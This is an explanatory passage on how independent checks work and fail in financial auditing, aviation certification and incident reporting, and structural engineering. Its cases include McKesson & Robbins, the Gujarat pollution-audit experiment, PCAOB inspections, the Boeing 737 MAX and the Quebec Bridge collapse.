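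The ruling meant that auditors were not liable for every fraud they missed. Its weakness is that a skilled fraudster avoids arousing suspicion. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied Lopes's standard in a case about a cashier who had stolen from his employer for nearly six years. It decided that the auditors had no duty to compare the bank's deposit slips with the cash book, because nothing had made them doubt the cashier. Courts have since expected more of auditors. In a 2007 negligence case, for example, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether the auditors had obtained independent verification.

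### The McKesson and Robbins fraud

In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally required outside audits of companies that sold securities to the public. Independent accountants generally had to certify the financial statements these companies filed, according to a 1947 speech from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins soon showed that certification did not guarantee accurate statements.

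The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really named Philip Musica. According to the American Institute of Accountants' summary of the evidence (1939), the balance sheet at the end of 1937 listed about $70 million of stock and customers' debts, of which some $19 million did not exist. Musica and two of his brothers allegedly ran the scheme from inside the company under false names, while a fourth brother helped from outside.

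Executives at McKesson & Robbins invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. They used dummy companies as the supposed suppliers, sales agent and bank, and forged contracts, invoices, shipping notices and monthly statements. Price Waterhouse's auditors compared stock lists with stock records, prices with invoices and trade journals, and customers' debts with later payments. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. When the fraud was exposed, one Price Waterhouse man called the crude drug operation "the best-run department in the business," according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. The papers had agreed because the same people forged them all, so the checks were far from statistically independent.

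The auditors had not written to the customers to ask whether they owed the money. They had suggested this to Musica, who asked them not to. They also had not inspected the drugs, which until 1935 were supposedly on the company's premises in Bridgeport, Connecticut. A member from Georgia, in comments collected by the American Institute of Accountants (1939), asked why auditors spent so much time verifying perhaps $3 million of cash and, in some cases, almost none verifying $40 million of inventory.

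In October 1939 the institute made both missing steps normal practice wherever they were practicable and reasonable. Under its instructions, which appear in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), auditors would attend the counting of stock and write directly to debtors if the amounts were significant. Watching the count instead of taking the manager's word for it reversed part of the Kingston judgment.

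The new steps might still have failed against Musica. From 1935 the drugs were supposedly held by five Canadian suppliers, and the written confirmations that the auditors received from them by post were all forged. Replies from invented customers could have been forged too. Under the 1939 rules, auditors could accept written confirmation from an outside warehouse, but they had to inquire further if the stock was a large part of the company's assets. They would have had a better chance of detecting the fraud by checking whether the warehouse existed than by only asking what was in it.

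### Materiality, sampling and reasonable assurance

The institute also explained that auditors would not promise to find every fraud because they would have to examine every transaction, at a cost most businesses could not justify. Auditors therefore offer reasonable assurance and look for material misstatements, those large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts.

As a rule of thumb, auditors often set the materiality threshold at 5% of profit before tax, which is $5 million for a company that earns $100 million. This is only a starting point, because a much smaller misstatement can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a crime. Small errors can also add up to a material misstatement, so auditors keep a running total of those they find.

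Auditors rely on samples for much of their work. If a share *p* of ledger entries is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries includes at least one wrong entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
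| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The size of the ledger hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. An auditor who finds no errors in 149 entries can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are wrong, whether the ledger has 10,000 entries or 10 million. But a ledger of a million entries that passes this test could still contain nearly 20,000 errors.

The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong entry in the sample. Suppose the auditor misses half of them, which would not be unusual for a human checker. An error rate of 2% then leads to as many detections as a rate of 1% would with a perfect checker. The chance of finding an error in a sample of 60 falls from 70% to 45%, and the sample needed for 95% confidence doubles to 299.

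A random sample of entries is likely to miss a rare but very large error. If one entry in 100,000 is false, a sample of 149 will include it in about one of every 670 audits. Auditors therefore examine the largest items individually, or draw the sample so that every dollar has the same chance of selection, which makes large entries more likely to appear.

The McKesson auditors examined false entries, but every one came with convincing papers, so better sampling would not have exposed the fraud. About 27% of the dollars listed as inventory and customers' debts were false, and even ten dollars picked at random would have included a false one about 96% of the time.

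### Who hires and pays the auditor

An auditor can also find a misstatement and decide not to report it. The energy company Enron kept large debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships, and it collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it fell out with Enron's managers.

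Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited and made a committee of outside directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. But companies still paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The researchers knew of no enacted reform, in any country, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

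Researchers tested an audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The measurements cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but factories paid an average of 24,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

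The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the ordinary system, and the others had four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

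Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers rechecked, they found 59% over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | In auditors' reports | In engineers' rechecks |
|---|---|---|
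| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Factories with reformed audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study.

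The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If pay rose without rechecks, auditors could take the money without doing better work, and rechecks would have less effect if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A listed company's accounts are harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions because many of the figures depend on judgement.

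### Audits that officials know are coming

Every factory in the Gujarat study was already subject to audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) examined what happens when an audit changes from unlikely to certain. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A government agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before building began, Olken told officials in randomly selected villages that auditors would definitely come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

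To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village said it had spent. He also built test roads to find out how much sand and gravel is normally lost during honest construction.

Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. On a typical project of $8,800, that reduction is about $750. Officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, so they may have partly switched to favouritism.

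Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. One likely reason is that most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure, such as faulty paperwork, and could not have proved a crime. The audits nevertheless reduced theft by almost a third, so judging them only by the thefts they exposed would greatly understate their value.

Olken also tried to strengthen checking by the villagers by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and the change could have been due to chance. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later found, in *Monitoring Corruption*, that this average combined a large effect where no audit was planned with none where one was. They argue that villagers made less effort when they expected the auditors to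 do the job, much as two people checking the same work may each rely on the other.

### How frauds come to light

External audit detected few of the cases in the largest collection of data on fraud inside organisations. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest Report to the Nations from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13% and external audit 2%, although an outside firm audited the financial statements of 83% of the organisations.

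Part of the explanation is that external auditors look for material misstatements, and most of these frauds were too small to qualify. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in the accounts of a large company. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, and their median loss was $1 million. The frauds that external auditors found typically cost more than three times the overall median.

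The data also leave out every fraud that an audit prevented. Suppose 100 employees would steal if nobody audited the accounts, and the prospect of an audit deters 50. Of the 50 who steal anyway, external auditors catch one and other people catch the rest. External audit then accounts for 2% of detected frauds, even though it prevented half of the thefts. The data also leave out undetected frauds, which may differ from the detected ones.

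ACFE also compares organisations with and without particular safeguards. The median loss was $100,000 with an external audit and $150,000 without one. Surprise audits were associated with a median loss of $74,000 instead of $149,000, and with frauds that lasted 8 months instead of 16. These gaps are consistent with deterrence and earlier detection, but organisations that pay for surprise audits probably take other precautions. Olken's study is better evidence because he chose at random which villages would be audited.

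### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the largest American audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its most serious finding about an individual audit is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without having gathered enough suitable evidence to support it, either on the accounts or on the company's controls over financial reporting. A firm can receive this finding even if the accounts were correct.

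In August 2026 the board published the results of its 2025 inspections. The combined rate for the Big Four firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for each of the four and for the next two largest firms.

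| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors select most of the audits they review for apparent risk, so these rates do not measure the share of all audits that are deficient. The rates could also change if the board changed how it selects audits.

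The firms say their work has improved. EY attributes its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte credits its use of AI alongside human judgement. All six firms improved in both years, as one would expect if they had been correcting faults found in earlier inspections.

In September 2026 George Kramer, who had spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questioned the Big Four's inspection results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Their deficiency rate had fallen from 20% to 8%, but the earlier trend would have brought it only to between 14% and 17%. He puts the odds that chance explains the drop at one in 14,000, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed.

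Kramer suspects the inspections. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The board had published a study of the previous year's improvement but did not explain this much larger one. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer thinks some may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. He admits that he is speculating about a process that the law keeps confidential.

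His doubts apply mainly to the latest results. The 2024 reports are dated a full year before the new chair took office, so the change of leadership can't explain the fall from 26% to 20%. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it explains the fall to 8%. A second team could check by re-inspecting a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's verdicts, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. As a quicker step, Kramer suggests that the directors who hire these firms ask whether the draft reports contained findings that the final ones omit.

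### Audit as ritual

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing can become a ritual that comforts people without giving them much information. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control and the records those systems produce. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit, so even strict inspections might reward the wrong thing. After a scandal, the public demands more audits and seldom asks whether the earlier ones were useful.

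The ordinary system in Gujarat fits this description closely. Factories paid auditors too little to prepare honest reports. The regulator thought the reports unreliable, so its review of them was what Duflo and colleagues call "mostly pro forma". Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator did not act on the reports.

But many of the same auditors produced useful reports once somebody else paid them and checked their readings. This suggests that audits become rituals because of how people organise them, and that this can be reversed. The Indonesian case is harder to reconcile with Power's argument. Those auditors mostly found fault with procedures, as he would predict, but officials stole less because they knew the auditors were coming.

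Power's criticism suggests a third explanation for the Big Four's results. PCAOB inspectors rely heavily on a firm's files to judge whether it gathered enough evidence. A firm could therefore lower its deficiency rate by documenting its work more thoroughly, without getting better at detecting false accounts. One way to test this explanation is to count how many companies later have to correct accounts that their auditors approved, although such corrections can take years to appear and depend on someone discovering the error.

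## Certification, inspection and incident reporting in aviation

Aviation has a clearer measure than finance of whether its checks work, because an airliner crash becomes public within hours, while false accounts can go unnoticed for years. It also has more kinds of checks, because a design can be dangerous, a factory can build a good design badly, and a crew can mishandle a sound aircraft.

### Checks over an airliner's life

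| Layer | Who checks | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Design approval | The manufacturer's engineers and the aviation authority | Dangerous designs |
| Production approval | Factory inspectors, whom the authority audits | Aircraft that differ from the approved design |
| Maintenance | Mechanics, with a second inspector for critical tasks | Wear, damage and faulty repairs |
| Crew checks | Two pilots, using checklists | Slips before and during a flight |
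| Accident investigation | A body separate from the regulator | Errors that every other layer missed, including the regulator's own |

Before airlines can fly a new model, an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer submits calculations, test results and analyses of what would happen if parts failed. For the most dangerous failures, this evidence has to support the one-in-a-billion target, which testing alone can't demonstrate. A production certificate then lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

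US airlines must also list the maintenance tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it. This doesn't protect against a mistake that both people make. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost their oil in flight. The crew restarted one and landed. Airlines now generally avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft that flies routes far from any airport.

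No layer of oversight can replace another. A factory inspector checks an aircraft against its drawings, so a dangerous design will pass inspection if workers build it as drawn.

### How the main practices began

On 30 October 1935, a prototype Boeing bomber, the Model 299, took off in Ohio, climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. Two of the men aboard died. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that kept the control surfaces from moving while the plane was on the ground. The pilots were among the most experienced available, so more training was not an obvious remedy. Army pilots instead wrote checklists, short lists of steps to confirm at each stage of a flight. Checklists have helped less in software review, perhaps because code reviewers have to find errors nobody has listed rather than confirm a few known steps as pilots do.

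Another crash in 1935 showed why investigators should be independent. It killed US senator Bronson Cutting, and the government bureau that investigated it also ran the radio aids that guided aircraft. A Senate committee accused the bureau of overlooking its own failings. After several reorganisations, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in 1975. The NTSB publishes causes and recommendations but can't make rules or punish anyone. International rules likewise require investigators to focus on preventing accidents instead of assigning blame.

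Many countries don't follow these rules. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that countries had completed 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa.

Incident reporting grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

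The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

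Two more accidents changed how crews work together. At Tenerife in 1977, a captain began his take-off while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer had asked whether the runway was clear, but the captain dismissed the question, and the collision killed 583 people. The following year, a United flight ran out of fuel in Oregon while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, although the flight engineer had mentioned the fuel. Airlines then developed crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew members to make them plainly.

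### Errors on normal flights

Voluntary reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. To find out, airlines put observers in the cockpit's spare seat on normal flights. The FAA traces the method to a 1994 partnership between Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas to learn whether crews used their training on real flights. According to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), the first audit to cover both threats and errors took place at Continental Airlines in 1996. A threat is a difficulty that the crew did not cause, such as bad weather. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 73% of flights in an audit of IranAir met at least one threat.

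Errors are common even on flights where nobody deliberately breaks a rule. Drawing on a large archive of flight audits, the Flight Safety Foundation reports an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on these flights. When a crew deliberately broke one procedure, the average was 3.9. Both groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder conditions probably don't explain the difference. Crews who deliberately break procedures may be less careful in general.

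According to mid-2000s summaries of the archive, about 80% of flights had at least one error, and crews mismanaged about a quarter of errors. A mismanaged error leads to another error or leaves the aircraft in a worse state, such as flying too fast on its approach. The other three-quarters had no such effect, either because the crew corrected them or because they turned out not to matter.

Crews may behave better with an observer behind them, so these figures could be too low. They would be lower still if pilots expected punishment. Aero Crew News' *Part 4* explains that the audits work only if pilots know airlines will use the results solely to improve operations. A representative of the international pilots' federation asked for legal protections on the same grounds at a 2004 conference, according to slides published by the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO, 2004).

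### Accident rates and their causes

| Airline accidents worldwide | 2024 | 2025 | Average, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Accidents | 54 | 51 | 44 |
| Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Deaths on board | 244 | 394 | 198 |

These IATA figures don't show that flying became more dangerous in 2025. If the true average is six fatal accidents a year, eight or more would occur by chance in about one year in four. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for 77% of deaths in 2025.

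Fatal accidents have become rarer over the longer term. Airlines had one per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, researchers at MIT, calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. If crews make 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, they now make roughly 12 million for each fatal accident. This comparison is only rough, because the error and accident rates come from different periods and airlines.

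It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from oversight. Over the same decades, jet engines became far more reliable, satellite navigation replaced weaker radio aids, and computers began warning pilots of high ground and nearby aircraft. But aircraft technology can't explain everything, because airlines around the world fly the same few models of jet and still have different accident rates. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 5.4 jet accidents per million flights, compared with 1.2 for North American airlines. Oversight may explain part of that gap, but so may airports, navigation aids and older fleets. The African rate is also imprecise, because it is based on only about three accidents a year.

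Airlines that had passed IATA's own safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 2.55. Those rates imply about 30 accidents among the audited airlines and 21 among the rest, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the audit may not be the cause, because well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit and pass it. The other airlines may also fly more turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets. IATA also has an interest in the audit programme's success.

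The effects of oversight and technology are also hard to separate because regulators often require the technology. Shortly after the TWA 514 crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. These devices prevent crashes, but airlines might have taken much longer to install them without the order.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. False sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.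 Both crews lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who were supposed to act on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several occasions when these employees knew of a problem.

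| Date | What happened at Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic | Four representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
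| December 2015 | A representative asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds | Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, and officials who didn't know of the change agreed |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about false readings after a test flight | Colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

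Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds. After analysing what would happen if parts of MCAS failed, Boeing made the system more powerful, and therefore more dangerous, but did not repeat the analysis.

Pressure from their employer may help explain the representatives' silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They depended on Boeing for their pay, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories whose emissions they measured.

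The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that most authorities delegate certification work. It says that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. With the MAX, though, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Some FAA engineers lacked experience with key parts of the aircraft, and Boeing's documents never described MCAS as one complete system, so even an honest and diligent reader could have missed the danger.

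The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process was well suited to checking separate changes against separate rules, but the danger came from how MCAS, the sensor and a startled crew would interact.

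The crashes led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they show a dangerous angle. In late 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations from the DOT Office of Inspector General, but at the time the office still considered it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem at Boeing.

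### How a missing record prevented an inspection

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The pilots landed safely, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

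The trouble began in September 2023, when an inspection by Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. A contractor for Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, recorded that he had replaced them, but a Boeing inspector noticed that someone had only painted over them. To replace the rivets properly, workers had to open the plug and remove its bolts.

Boeing's rules required anyone who disturbed finished work to create a removal record. The record would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and required an inspector to approve the result. The factory's tracking system even contained a reminder to create the record first.

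1. On 18 September, someone opened the plug without creating the record. The one door specialist with experience of the job was on leave.
2. On 19 September, someone closed the plug during the evening shift, when no door specialists were on duty. A photograph from that evening shows no bolts in the three visible positions.
3. On 20 September, an inspector approved the rivet job. She checked that the paperwork was complete, without looking at the aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the plug.

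The second check was therefore not independent of the first. It relied on the mechanics' records, so work missing from the records was not inspected. Pilots had little chance of catching the fault later. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, and the NTSB judged that a crew member would not readily have noticed the movement on a walk around the aircraft. None of the workers who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

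Boeing and the FAA had plenty of warning about the removal instructions, which were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than requirements. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years, and they had been involved in 16 cases of non-compliance since 2018. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at the factory and alleged 68 breaches, but none of these findings mentioned the removal instructions. The FAA's system for planning audits could not reliably identify repeated problems, and the agency usually destroyed enforcement records after five years.

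CBS News reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said Boeing and the FAA should have seen the deficiencies. Her judgement has better support than most made in hindsight, because written records of the problem existed before the accident.

After the blowout, the FAA ordered inspections of similar aircraft and found the bolts in place on every one inspected. It stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, put more inspectors in the factories and required a plan for improving quality. Boeing now requires new door workers to do each task ten times under supervision, and only people with extra training can start a removal. An aircraft can't move to the next position in the factory with key work unfinished unless someone assesses the risk.

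Boeing also redesigned the plug with extra devices to hold it in place. Workers can't fit the interior panel until they have engaged these devices, and cords keep removed bolts hanging in view. In May 2025 the redesign still needed certification, and Boeing expected to start fitting it to new aircraft in 2026. The redesign is probably the most dependable of the changes because it works even if nobody creates a record.

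### Conditions that make reporting useful

Reporting depends partly on protecting the people who report, which is harder for an employer such as Boeing than for NASA. Most factory workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, but few had used the formal system. One team leader doubted that it was anonymous and felt exposed to retaliation as the company tried to find out who had opened the plug.

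Reporting also works only if someone fixes the problem. Between January 2019 and April 2024, Boeing employees filed 35 reports about the removal instructions. Boeing also disclosed nine breaches to the FAA, which waives penalties for companies that promptly admit a violation and correct it. The problem still persisted until the accident.

People report more willingly when they share an interest in safety. Pilots are aboard the aircraft they fly, and a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from others, so airlines gain from warning competitors about a confusing landing approach. Interests were less closely aligned on the 737 MAX, where emphasising MCAS could have meant costly pilot training.

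Reporting works best when most dangerous mistakes end in near misses, because the people involved survive to describe them. Even then, the report has to include the important fact. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem on another flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew regained control by switching off power to the motor that was moving the tail. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, and the next day's crew never learned how the previous crew had regained control.

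## Independent checking in structural and mechanical engineering

Engineers have a second engineer check the calculations for a bridge or large building because the first clear sign of a mistake may be a collapse. They can test samples of steel, scale models and single joints, but they can't load a finished bridge until it breaks and then rebuild it with the weak joint corrected, so they depend on calculations for the structure as a whole. When a fault appears on one aircraft, airlines can correct it on the others of the same model, but most bridges and large buildings are one of a kind.

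Engineering also makes one named person answerable for a design. Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, and all the other US states followed. A licensed engineer stamps the final drawings with a personal seal. Missouri law, as quoted in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, makes the engineer "personally responsible" for the contents of every document that carries the seal. But a licence shows only that the engineer once met a standard of education and experience, and their latest design may still be wrong.

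### What safety margins cover

Engineers make structures stronger than the expected load requires. This safety margin allows for large crowds, high winds and weak batches of steel. Suppose the load on a joint averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 15, and the joint's strength averages 200 tonnes with a standard deviation of 20. Strength exceeds load by 100 tonnes on average, and the standard deviation of that gap is √(15² + 20²), or 25. If the gap follows a bell curve, the joint fails only when the gap is at least four standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000.

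If the designer overlooks half the load, the true load averages 200 tonnes, the same as the joint's strength, so the joint fails about half the time. If one joint in 1,000 has such a mistake, the average failure probability rises to about 1 in 1,900, nearly all of it due to the mistakes. A checker who catches 90% of them reduces the probability to about 1 in 12,000. Making every joint 25% stronger would help almost as much, but every structure would need extra material, and the added strength would still not be enough for a larger mistake.

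Teaching material from JCSS (2025), an international committee on structural safety, treats design, which keeps capacity above demand, as a separate task from quality control, which keeps errors out. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* (2017) notes that structures fail most often because of human errors in design and construction, and seldom because of unusually high loads or weak materials.

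### From boiler explosions to the ASME code

A boiler holds pressurized water well above its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, much of the water turns to steam at once and can throw the boiler through a wall. In April 1865, boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the next year, following earlier schemes in Manchester, England. Hartford had to pay if a boiler it insured exploded, so it wanted its inspectors to find faults. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the opposite incentive, because the factories chose and paid them.

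Boiler inspectors look for corrosion, test the safety valve, and fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure above its working level. Cold water stores little energy, so a boiler that fails this test leaks instead of exploding. But a boiler that passes may still have a slowly growing crack. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden where two plates overlapped.

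Massachusetts issued rules for boiler construction in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a model code, dated 1914, that states could adopt. It set standards for materials and plate thickness, and it banned overlapping lengthwise joints in large boiler shells. Such joints had hidden cracks from inspectors. Today, an inspector who doesn't work for the manufacturer, and often works for an insurer, also examines boilers during manufacture.

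By one widely repeated count, North America had about 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910, or 250 a year. Deadly explosions are now rare, even though many modern boilers run at much higher pressures. Inspection and the code probably deserve much of the credit, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much, because other things changed over those decades. Steel improved, welding replaced rivets, and automatic controls began cutting off the fuel when the water ran low. Factories switched from steam engines to electric motors, so fewer people worked beside a boiler. The number of explosions also can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many boilers were in use.

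### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

On 29 August 1907, the half-built Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* puts the death toll at 75 workers and describes the bridge as the longest cantilever anyone had attempted. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to badly designed lower chords, the large steel members in compression. Peter Szlapka, of the contractor Phoenix Bridge Company, had designed the chords, and the owner's consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had approved them.

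Few bridge engineers in North America had Cooper's reputation. He had recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and allowing higher stresses in the steel. In July 1903, a government bridge engineer named Douglas criticised those stresses. His superior, Collingwood Schreiber, accepted Cooper's judgement but proposed hiring another engineer to examine and correct the drawings. Cooper protested, "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." The contractor objected too, and Schreiber dropped the plan. A new government order still required Schreiber to approve every drawing, but his department treated Cooper's signature as practically final.

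Cooper was nearly seventy, rarely well enough to leave New York, and never visited the site while the steelwork was going up. He had to pay any assistants out of his own salary, which the commission considered too small even for him alone. He did routine work that a junior could have done, and had no time to examine the data and theories behind the design. The commission wrote that his involvement produced "a false feeling of security".

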